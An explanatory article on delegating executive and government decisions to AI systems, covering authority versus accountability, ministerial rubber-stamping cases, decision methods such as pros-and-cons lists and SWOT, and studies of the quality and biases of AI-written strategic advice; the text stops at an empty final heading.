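# Delegating executive and government decisions to AI systems: advisory tools, over-reliance and the question of AI in office

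## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision means giving another party the power to make it, within limits, on one's behalf. Large organisations depend on delegation. A parliament leaves hospital planning to a health minister, who leaves most of it to officials, and a company's shareholders leave nearly all decisions to a board of directors. Software has contributed to such decisions for decades, usually as a decision-support tool, which informs a decision that a person still makes. Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write analyses in ordinary language. They have expanded software's role considerably, because anyone can ask one for the case for and against a merger or a hospital closure. Agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, can also carry out the decision.

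*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as allocating tasks together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, so asking for advice is not yet delegation. These three are not always transferred together. A chief executive can give a program authority by changing a setting, but this does not change who is legally accountable, that is, who must explain and justify their decisions to a body that can question, judge and sanction them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, also distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions a system may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice.

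### From advice to office

In an invented case, a health minister must decide whether to close a small maternity unit in a country town. The unit delivers about 300 babies a year and struggles to keep doctors on duty at night, but residents want it to stay open. The nearest larger hospital is fifty minutes away by road. Closing the unit would bring mothers to specialists who deal with emergencies every week, but more women would have to travel by road while in labour.

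An AI system could enter this decision at any of six points.

| What the AI system does | In the maternity case | Who can stop the decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Collects birth numbers, staffing gaps and travel times | The minister | The minister |
| Lists considerations | Writes out pros and cons, or a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, threats) | The minister | The minister |
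| Recommends | Advises closure | The minister, by not signing | The minister |
| Decides unless a person objects | Closes the unit in 14 days if nobody intervenes | The minister, for 14 days | The minister, for staying silent too |
| Decides alone | Orders the closure under a power the minister gave it | Nobody beforehand; the minister can withdraw the power later, and a court may quash the order | The minister who gave the power, who may be unable to explain the choice |
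| Holds the post | Is the health minister | Whoever can overrule or dismiss a minister | Unclear: the duty to answer belongs to the post, and nobody can punish a program |

An unread recommendation to close the unit leaves it open, but if the system decides unless somebody objects, the unit will close even if nobody reads the decision. This is a large change, though it may look like a small adjustment to office procedure.

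Engineers have long drawn up scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts AI agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission, and an observer can only watch. The scale has no level for holding office, because it describes a machine's relation to its user and a minister has no user. An office is a position to which law or a charter attaches powers and duties, so giving one to a machine is a legal act as well as a technical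 one. A few institutions have tried something similar, with an AI board member called SKAI in Kazakhstan and an AI "minister" called Diella in Albania.

### Who really decides

The table records who has the right to decide. Practice can differ, and it did so well before language models.

In March 2016 Australia's immigration minister cancelled the visa of Moses Folau, a New Zealander with convictions for violence. Officials had prepared the file, a form with options to circle, and a draft statement of the minister's reasons. The minister circled "cancellation" and signed the draft unchanged. Folau's lawyers then formally asked the minister to admit that he had done the same in every such case since taking office about fifteen months earlier. He did not properly dispute this, so under the court's rules he was taken to have admitted it. Folau argued that a draft might match a minister's own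 reasoning once by coincidence, but not every time for fifteen months.

Folau lost his case in the Federal Court of Australia, *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). All three judges held that signing someone else's draft does not by itself prove that the minister failed to decide personally. Two of them added that the practice was a cause for concern and that the law does not permit a minister merely to rubber-stamp the department's reasons. The minister must engage in an "active intellectual process", and Folau could not show that this had been missing. Nobody proved that the minister had left the papers unread, which would have been hard for anyone outside the room to do.

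Five months earlier, in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two other men had successfully challenged the same minister's decisions because emails established the timing. The Federal Court of Australia found that he had had at most 43 minutes to consider two files of roughly 370 and 330 pages, and it set both decisions aside. In a later case, the court found no failure to consider the matter properly where the minister had spent about an hour on the decision. The signatures alone would not have shown how long the minister spent on each decision.

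Economists have a vocabulary for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model also explains why a sensible superior may rubber-stamp. She learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and her subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, since choosing blind could be worse. His proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their aims agree. Her expected payoff is

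*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost to her of becoming informed.

The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, where *E* is the share of cases the superior fully understands and *e* is the share the subordinate fully understands. If a minister fully understands one file in ten and her department fully understands nine in ten, the department decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of what she signs.

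The formula also implies that a minister gains less from reading the file as her adviser becomes better informed and more like-minded. A small increase in *E* is worth *B*(1 − α*e*) per unit, before subtracting the effort it takes. With α at 0.5 and *e* at 0.9, the figure is 0.55*B*. Raising them to 0.9 and 0.95 reduces it to about 0.15*B*. Aghion and Tirole had human advisers in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI. A good AI adviser gives a busy minister a sound reason to read less, and she gradually loses real authority while still signing every form. The reason is sound only if she knows roughly what α and *e* are. With a language model she has to guess, and a guess that is too high leads to over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for systems that ask a person to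 sign off.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case disagreed, because in its view the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. The ruling interprets a data-protection rule about individuals, so it would not govern a minister's choice about a hospital. But it does mean that calling a product advisory does not settle whether its output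 counts as a decision.

### Why decisions at the top are hard to judge

A credit score is fairly easy to check because lenders make many similar loans and know within a few years who repaid. The maternity decision is harder to check because there aren't many similar decisions to compare it with, and its outcome won't be clear within a few years.

The minister may face a handful of such closures in a whole career, each with its own roads, staff and birth rate. Results come slowly and in small numbers. Suppose that one birth in 500 at the unit ends in serious harm that a larger hospital would have prevented. With 300 births a year, that makes an average of 0.6 cases a year, and more than half of all years would pass without one. If the true risk were twice as high, three years in ten would still pass without a case. Even over five years, the more dangerous unit would have about a 15 per cent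 chance of showing three cases or fewer, and three is the average for the safer unit. By then the minister has probably moved on. Once the unit closes, nobody can observe what would have happened had it stayed open.

People also disagree about what would count as success. An obstetrician may care most about rare catastrophes, a family without a car about the fifty-minute journey, and the finance ministry about freeing the money for other uses. Better data can sharpen the estimate of each effect, but it can't determine how many anxious journeys are worth accepting to prevent one injury. An AI system that recommends closure has given some weight to each of these concerns, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

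For these reasons it helps to separate a decision's outcome from its quality, meaning how sound it was given what could be known at the time. Suppose the minister studies the evidence, consults the town's residents, pays for an extra ambulance and closes the unit, with good grounds for expecting fewer injured babies. Two months later a bridge that had passed its inspection collapses, an ambulance has to turn back, and a child suffers harm that the old unit would have prevented. The decision was still a good one, despite the terrible outcome. A different minister might make a poor decision by keeping the unit open without looking at the file, and still have five years without an incident. Scoring advisers, human or AI, by results alone therefore partly rewards luck, which does not average out over so few cases.

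### How boards use AI now

Company boards already use AI, almost entirely in an advisory role. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom work, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Directors and executives use it to analyse papers before meetings and to check their own thinking for bias. The bank's corporate governance director told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling" such tools. Board Intelligence, a London firm, supplies the agent. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, imagines a later version that could interrupt a meeting to disagree, but calls giving an AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

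Other boards use AI to argue the opposing side. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal; at another, the chief executive has it play an activist investor. Birchall heard both stories from the head of Diligent, which sells board software, and neither company is named. But Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that for now the tools mostly summarise board papers and tidy up minutes.

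Using AI only to summarise can still shift real authority, either to the machine or to the people who read its summaries. Directors work part-time and depend on management for most of what they know. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* points out that AI lets them examine market data and years of old board papers themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that makes it easier for the board to become informed, so it can overrule management more often. The board loses this gain if directors come to depend on the software's summary instead of management's.

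The most quoted figure comes from a survey in which 49 per cent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. Board Intelligence, which supplies Lloyds, commissioned the survey. According to the firm's own release, *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the 405 respondents were non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with revenues above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, reports that another 34 per cent had discussed AI at board level without proposing any specific change, and 15 per cent had left the matter to management. None of these figures shows a board delegating a decision to AI. Chandler describes the 49 per cent as having reached the implementation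 stage, which is generous, since those boards report only discussion.

Surveys of use give higher numbers. In a poll of 104 directors of American public companies, reported in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, and 54 per cent said their company had no guidance for it. The research arm of Diligent, which sells board software, was a partner in the poll. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, puts use at 92 per cent. The consulting firm Deloitte describes adoption by boards as early-stage and inconsistent, with nearly half of public companies not expressly supporting it. These findings are compatible if most of the use is private, as when a director pastes a board paper into a chatbot at home although the board has not adopted AI.

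Whether to delegate more decisions to AI systems depends on three questions that people often treat as one. Does advice from an AI system lead to better decisions than people would make without it? Could an AI system do the whole job of a chief executive or a minister? And is it entitled to hold the post, meaning that current law allows it and that it has a right to make decisions that bind other people?

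## What lists of pros and cons and SWOT analyses can and cannot do

Leaders now ask AI systems for lists of pros and cons and SWOT analyses, but people made both by hand long before. Some limits of these analyses come from the method, so they remain even when a language model fills in every box perfectly.

### Franklin's two columns

Benjamin Franklin gave the classic instructions for a list of pros and cons in a 1772 letter to the English chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important personal decision. Franklin replied that he knew too little to advise him what to decide, but could explain how to decide. He thought such cases were hard chiefly because "all the Reasons pro and con are not present to the Mind" at once. People waver because they think of some reasons one day and others the next.

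Franklin divides half a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and for three or four days notes down reasons as they occur to him. He then estimates the weight of each. If a reason on one side seems equal to one on the other, he strikes out both, and if one pro seems equal to two cons, he strikes out all three. When he can see where the balance lies, he waits a day or two in case anything new comes up, and then decides. He admits that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra, but he thinks comparing them makes him less likely to act rashly.

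Listing the pros and cons is the easy part, and a list that stops there can mislead. An official might, for example, draw one up for a minister deciding whether to close a rural maternity unit.

| For closing | Against closing |
|---|---|
| Mothers give birth near specialists who handle emergencies every week | Women in labour face a fifty-minute drive |
| The unit's running costs end | Families without a car struggle to get to appointments |
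| The hospital stops paying agency doctors to cover nights | The town loses a service that residents want |
| The ministry can spend the money on other services | |
| Staff join a larger team, which is easier to keep at full strength | |

The table gives five reasons for closing and three against, but three of the five rest on the same saving. The agency doctors' pay is part of the running costs, and the money for other services is the money that closing would save. Counting the saving once leaves three reasons on each side. Every line in the table is true, and the official may not have meant to favour closure. Franklin's method of cancelling reasons against each other might also miss the overlap. The minister might cancel the long drive against the running costs, then the families without a car against the agency doctors' pay, and so count part of the saving twice.

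The list also omits probabilities, so its entries about specialists and the long drive would be the same whether closing the unit did more good or more harm. On the risk assumed earlier, closing would prevent an average of 0.6 cases of serious harm a year among the unit's 300 births. If one journey in 1,000 ended in comparable harm, closing would cause 0.3 cases a year, fewer than it prevented. If one journey in 400 did, closing would cause 0.75 cases, more than it prevented.

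The list of reasons for and against closing also leaves out other options. The ministry could keep a midwife-run unit for low-risk births and send riskier ones to the large hospital, but someone can write the whole list without thinking of this.

### Putting numbers on the weights

Decision analysts replace the columns with a sum. They choose the criteria that matter, score each option on each criterion, and give each criterion a weight:

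*V*(option) = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the option's score on a criterion, from 0 to 100, and *w* is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* lists this formula as the linear additive model. The table applies it to the maternity unit with invented scores, where a higher score on cost means a cheaper option.

| Option | Safety | Access | Cost | Total with weights 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
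|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the unit | 60 | 20 | 90 | 50.5 | 64 |
| Keep it as it is | 50 | 80 | 30 | 57.5 | 48 |
| Keep it for low-risk births only | 60 | 70 | 40 | 60.5 | 54 |

Keeping the unit as it is beats closing it by 57.5 to 50.5 under the first set of weights, but closing it wins by 64 to 48 under the second. The scores before weighting are the same in both cases, so two ministers could agree on every fact about the unit and still disagree about closing it. Listing more pros and cons would not settle their dispute, because a list does not include how much each item matters. A list about closure alone would also not have shown the minister that the midwife-run unit scores highest under the first set of weights.

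The sum also shows where the disagreement lies. Under the first set of weights, safety has the largest weight but adds only 5 points to the case for closing, because closing scores 60 on safety and keeping scores 50. Access adds 21 points to the case for keeping. If the minister holds the weight on safety at 0.5, closing overtakes keeping once the weight on access falls below about 0.29. If she leaves the weights alone, closing's safety score would have to rise from 60 to above 74 to change the result, so she can judge whether another safety study is worth waiting for.

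Weights are easy to get wrong because saying "safety matters most" doesn't settle how much weight safety should get. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, which takes into account how far apart the best and worst options are on each criterion. Suppose an analyst rescales the scores for closing and keeping so that the better option gets 100 on each criterion and the worse one gets 0. If the minister keeps her weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for cost, closing now wins by 65 to 35, a reversal of the ranking even though nothing about the hospital has changed. Because the small gap in safety now covers the whole scale, the weight for safety should shrink to about 0.14, with 0.6 for access and 0.26 for cost. Keeping then wins again, by 60 to 40.

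Adding the formula's terms is right only if the value of doing better on one criterion does not depend on the others. For example, a fifty-minute drive matters more in a town with no ambulance at night, and a plain sum leaves this out unless someone builds it into the scores.

### SWOT as it began and as companies use it

A SWOT analysis sorts reasons into four boxes instead of two columns. Many textbooks and articles trace it to Harvard Business School in the 1960s. Puyt, Lie and Madsen (2024), in *From SOFT approach to SWOT analysis, a historical reconstruction*, reject that account. The strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat had credited a 1963 conference at Harvard. When they asked him for his source, it was a conversation with Kenneth Andrews, one of the Harvard professors involved. The conference papers did not support the story. Another account says British consultants changed the letters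 of an earlier acronym at a seminar in a Zurich hotel in 1964, but those seminars only began in 1965, in California.

Puyt and colleagues instead trace SWOT to the Stanford Research Institute, which sold planning reports to large companies. In 1965 a group there under Robert Stewart published the SOFT approach, short for satisfactory, opportunities, faults and threats. The group tried the terms strengths and weaknesses in 1966, and a 1967 report brought all four modern terms together. The four-box grid appeared in a 1974 book by the British consultant John Argenti. Albert Humphrey, a member of Stewart's group, wrote in a Christmas letter that SOFT "was later changed to SWOT – don't ask." One of the three historians used to work with Humphrey, and many of the original reports have disappeared, but the dates alone rule out the Zurich story. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's historical accuracy* (Puyt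 and Madsen, 2024) found that the model explained SWOT well but made errors about its history.

The original SWOT procedure involved much more than filling in a grid. *The origins of SWOT analysis* (Puyt, Lie and Wilderom, 2023) describes how each manager wrote down eight to ten important issues facing their unit and graded each one with evidence. Groups of managers then discussed the issues, considering the needs of everyone with a stake in the company. Their proposals went to an executive committee, which set the strategy.

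Companies later used SWOT quite differently. Hill and Westbrook (1997), in *SWOT Analysis*, reviewed 50 companies in a British government scheme to improve manufacturing. More than 20 had used SWOT, with the help of 14 consulting firms. Their lists averaged over 40 factors, often too general to mean much. Nobody ranked the factors or checked whether they were true, and nobody used the results in the later stages of planning. This is strong evidence of a poor process in one scheme, but the review did not compare decisions made with and without SWOT, so it does not establish that SWOT made the companies' decisions worse.

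Stewart's procedure used short lists, required evidence and had a committee waiting for proposals, which guarded against the faults that Hill and Westbrook found. Their criticism therefore applies more to the grid alone than to the full method, though most people now use "SWOT" to mean just the grid.

SWOT's defenders can also say that its main use is to start a discussion. Helms and Nixon (2010), in *Exploring SWOT analysis*, reviewed a decade of academic articles and concluded that research supports it as a planning tool. A grid is quick to explain, and it gives people from different departments a reason to say what they know. At the maternity unit, a midwife might mention under "threats" that the town's only ambulance is often away at night, which the accountant drafting the closure plan had no way of knowing. The meeting would have been worthwhile even if nobody used the grid afterwards,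 and a review that looks only at what happened to the written results would not count this benefit. But this defence applies only when people do the SWOT together, because a consultant or a language model writing one alone would not bring out what the midwife knows.

### Arguing against one's own first view

The person listing the pros and cons usually leans one way already. Bond, Carlson and colleagues proposed in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (2006) that people form an early view of an option and interpret later information to fit it, and tested this in three experiments. A minister who already favours closure may easily find five pros and stop looking for cons after three.

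Telling such a person to be fair does not help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared that instruction with getting people to consider the opposite possibility, in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept what suits them and find fault with the rest. The other examined how people test their impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This held whether participants were asked outright to consider the opposite or given materials that made it more noticeable.

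These experiments measured bias, and less biased people do not always make better decisions. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an opposing explanation may simply compromise between the two, or become less certain and judge more moderately. That helps when the original judgement was too extreme, but it would worsen an extreme judgement that was correct, such as that a unit is too dangerous to stay open for another week.

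The effects can also be modest in business decisions. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, an experiment from 2024, some participants learned of a supplier's strong past record before rating it. Those who also had to consider the opposite rated the supplier lower on cost, at 5.75 instead of 6.21, and put their chance of using it again at 68 per cent instead of 74. Service ratings barely differed. The differences on cost and reuse were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which way the effect will go.

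People may also ignore advice to consider alternatives. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues point out that people often test one idea at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough. An AI system that argues the opposing side might spare them the effort of looking for alternatives. *Enhancing misinformation correction* hints that this could work. It reports that giving people arguments against a false claim worked better than asking them beforehand to think up explanations for both sides.

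### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recommend a stricter procedure, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. Before looking at a proposed acquisition, for example, a board agrees on a few key questions, such as how much the deal would save and how good the target's managers are. The team studying the deal rates the evidence on each question separately, without considering how important the question is. Directors then consider each rating in turn, first on their own and then as a group. Nobody may comment on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless someone finds a fact that would rule the deal out, such as accounting fraud. Kahneman said in an interview quoted by the NZ Herald that the aim is "to delay intuition".

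The evidence for this comes mostly from hiring. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman found that interviewers' overall impressions were poor predictors of which recruits would do well. He had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating given after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies also found structured interviews more accurate. This is evidence of better judgement as well as a better process, because researchers could check the ratings against later performance. The review *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that many studies have found decisions more accurate when people break the information into parts.

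There is much less evidence for company strategy. Kahneman and colleagues report that members of an unnamed venture capital firm said the protocol saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but acknowledge that quantitative effects "will take years to assess." The rest of their case is an analogy between choosing a candidate and choosing a strategy. The analogy is reasonable because a first impression can distort both choices, but an army can compare its scores with the records of many recruits, while a board makes too few large acquisitions to do the same.

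They also advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, because they argue that executives reject such schemes as mechanical and that fixed weights ignore how criteria affect one another. In the army an unweighted average did well, probably because all six traits helped to predict the same thing, a recruit's performance. The maternity unit is different because safety and cost favour closing it while access favours keeping it open, and nobody will be able to measure later how much each should have counted.

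Even if a minister declines to set weights, her decision implies something about them. If she accepts the scores for closing and keeping, and a weighted sum is an appropriate way to combine them, then choosing closure implies that her weight on cost plus a sixth of her weight on safety is greater than her weight on access. She could work this out after the discussion, when it can no longer displace her intuition, and ask herself whether she would defend that weighting to the town's residents.

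## How good AI-written strategic analysis is

The results of strategic decisions come too slowly for researchers to use them to score the advice. Instead, researchers compare AI-written analysis with experts' work, test whether the answer changes when important details do, or plant mistakes and check whether the model flags them. In an early exercise described in ANU's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can’t brief a minister*, students assessed what ChatGPT wrote when asked for a ministerial policy brief. All of them said it read well but was shallow. Later tests have measured more precisely what AI-written analysis gets right and wrong.

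### Lists of objectives

Decision-makers need to set objectives before they compare options. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, Decision Analysis, 2025) tested whether AI can write lists of objectives for organisations and public policy. Simon and Siebert took six problems, including the evacuation of large buildings and energy use in the US military, for which decision analysts had already published a carefully argued list. For each problem, they gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, a short request and then a longer one explaining what makes a good list. They rated the twelve AI-written lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original paper checked the ratings.

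| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone with a stake can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information they need | 5 |
| Essential | The list contains only what the choice depends on | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
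| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | The value of one objective does not depend on another | 2.75 |
| Concise | The list groups similar objectives | 2 |

Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists as a whole were poor. Nearly all had 20 items but still had gaps. Both lists for evacuating a building left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for military energy were nearly complete, perhaps because the experts had drawn their own objectives from public documents that the model may have seen in training.

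The most common fault was mixing means with ends. For self-driving vehicles, the model listed "minimize response time" as a separate objective, although a quick response matters mainly because it prevents crashes. The list of pros and cons for the maternity unit similarly counted one saving three times. Double counting of this kind can reverse a decision. Suppose an AI adds "maximise specialist cover at night" to the minister's three criteria, although specialist cover matters only because it makes births safer, which the safety score already includes. Closing the unit scores 100 on the new criterion and keeping it scores 20, and the minister gives the criterion as much weight as safety. After she scales the weights back to add up to 1, closing the unit wins by 67 to 45. Under the original three criteria, it lost by 57.5 to 50.5.

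The longer request told the model to leave out objectives that were only means to other objectives, but this had little effect. The request raised 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six. On two of the problems, Simon and Siebert then gave the model a critique of its first list and techniques for thinking up objectives. The model cut each list to six objectives, and the scores for avoiding redundancy rose to 5, from 2 on one problem and 2.5 on the other. But writing the critique required a trained decision analyst, and a minister working alone with a chatbot would not have that help.

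The two researchers knew that an AI had written the lists they rated. GPT-4o Mini was a cheap model even at the time, but trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 gave broadly similar results, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. The human standard was also very high. Ralph Keeney, who set out the nine properties, said both evacuation lists "are better than most individuals could create", but neither was fit for a serious analysis as it stood. People often struggle to name all their objectives, so a long and repetitive list can still help someone who knows how to prune it.

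### Business plans and rankings

An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), was more favourable. The researchers took ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and mentoring. They gave GPT-3.5 each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investing experience each rated ten plans without being told which ones the AI had written. The researchers had corrected the founders' grammar and spelling, so the AI's cleaner prose could not explain much of the difference in ratings.

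The raters recommended 57 per cent of the founders' plans for acceptance and about 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher overall, a small difference. They outscored the plans of founders whom the accelerator had turned down, but scored about the same as the plans it had accepted. GPT-3.5 also started from a problem that a founder had already spotted, and spotting the problem may be the hardest part of starting a company. The raters judged only documents, so their scores don't show which companies would have made money.

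Csaszar and colleagues also had a language model score 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors on the judging panel, so the model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. Agreement was strongest on a plan's finances and weakest on how innovative it was.

For *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), Doshi, Bell and colleagues had several language models rank business models, meaning descriptions of how a company would earn money. AI had written one set of 60, and the other 60 were competition entries. Single rankings were often inconsistent or biased, but rankings pooled across different models, prompts and assumed roles tended to resemble those of human experts.

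Averaging helps because some errors point in different directions and cancel out. Suppose that each AI score misses an option's true value by a shared error *b*, which every answer contains, plus a random error of typical size σ that differs from answer to answer. If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a typical error of

√(*b*² + σ²/*n*).

With *b* at 10 points and σ at 20, a single answer is typically off by about 22 points and the average of 16 answers by about 11. Averaging more answers can't bring the typical error below 10. If all 16 answers come from asking one model the same question, the error may be larger than 11 points because the model's random errors may be correlated. This is a good reason to vary the models and prompts, as Doshi and colleagues did.

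An error shared by all models does not change a ranking if it is the same for every option. A model that scores every plan ten points too high still puts them in the right order. But if all models score fashionable plans ten points too high, the order is wrong, and pooling their scores makes the wrong order look more certain.

### Fashionable advice

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, found a shared error of this kind. In Harvard Business Review in March 2026, they reported making seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between two opposing strategies in each of seven dilemmas. One dilemma was whether a company should stand out from its competitors or sell a standard product cheaply. Another was whether it should use technology to replace its workers or to help them. The researchers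 varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording, sometimes asking for pros and cons. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the total at 15,000 simulations.

Whatever the company, the models nearly always advised it to stand out, help its workers and plan for the long term. The models differed noticeably on only one dilemma, whether to explore new opportunities or make the most of existing strengths. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change their preference. Detailed descriptions of the company had a modest effect, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the research, *AI Strategy Consulting*. A newsletter, the Weekly AI Marketing Brief, reports a shift of about 11 per cent. If that means percentage points, a model that recommended standing out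 in 95 cases out of 100 would still do so in 84.

A leader may mistake a model's pros and cons for the reasons behind its recommendation, even though the model would have recommended the same thing to a very different company. When models didn't have to choose between two strategies, they often recommended combining them, for example by offering a distinctive product at the lowest price. Strategists consider this risky because it leaves a company without clear priorities.

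Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training text, where words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" does not. This is plausible, but testing which options models choose can't establish where the preference came from.

Giving everyone the same answer is not always a mistake, either. Suppose that standing out is the better strategy for 70 per cent of companies, but a short description doesn't show which companies these are. An adviser who always says "stand out" will be right 70 per cent of the time, while one who says it at random in 70 per cent of cases will be right only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So the more damaging finding is how little the answers changed when the researchers added detail. But the dilemmas had no known right answers, so it is hard to say how much the answers should have changed.

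The test also forces a choice between two strategies, which resembles a leader typing in two sentences about the company and asking what to do. A more careful user, such as a finance chief, can give the model five years of accounts and let it ask questions. If the accounts show that customers buy on price alone, the model can use that in its analysis.

Newer models may also do better, as models have improved quickly since GPT-5, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones. Better reasoning should help if the models went wrong because they analysed the company badly, but if the cause was a leaning towards certain words, a stronger model might write a more persuasive case for the same fashionable option. A leader can ask for the best case for the unfashionable option, as the Duisburg-Essen summary recommends.

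### Biases that show up in numbers

Bias is easier to demonstrate where a right answer exists, and one study does this for bias towards AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, four closed and seven with downloadable weights, including Qwen3.6-27B. They asked for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what company to start or where to invest. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. Recommending AI this often could be good advice, since nobody knows how often it ought to appear.

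The researchers had 11 models estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government records. The models overestimated pay by 11 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside AI. In 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10 per cent, while the real AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more than their counterparts. Every model overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for the others.

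The experiment did not cover returns on investment, but it gives a board reason to be careful when a model assesses a plan to buy AI. On a question closer to management, *BiasLab* (2026) similarly reports that all ten models it covers favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone. One simple check is to remove the word "AI" from a proposal, leave the costs and expected benefits unchanged, and see whether the model's estimate falls.

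Older models also made a well-known human error in ordering stock. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order goods before knowing the demand, and unsold goods are worthless. With a price *p* and a unit cost *c*, the most profitable order covers demand with probability (*p* − *c*)/*p*. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, set the price at 12 francs and made every demand from 1 to 300 equally likely. The best order is 225 units at a cost of 3 francs and 75 units at 9 francs. They ran GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B through 15 rounds at a time, told the models the demand after each round, and compared the average orders with those from an experiment on people published in 2000.

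| Who ordered | Average order when 225 is best | Average order when 75 is best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

People order too close to the average demand of 150, and so did the models. When goods were expensive, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and people 59 too many, so the model's error was 70 per cent larger. GPT-4 hardly reacted when the cost tripled, much as the strategy models hardly reacted to a different company. At a cost of 9 francs, the best order of 75 earns about 114 francs a round on average, the people's order of 134 earns about 46, and GPT-4's order of 175 loses about 84.

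Liu and colleagues report that the biases persisted when they put the correct formula in the prompt. GPT-4o did much better when demand was skewed, coming within four units of the best order. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so this failure may well be gone, and a retailer would use inventory software anyway. The harder problem is a decision with the same structure but no formula, such as how many hospital beds to build before knowing how many patients will come. Nobody would notice if the answer had drifted towards the middle.

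### Ambiguous and flawed instructions

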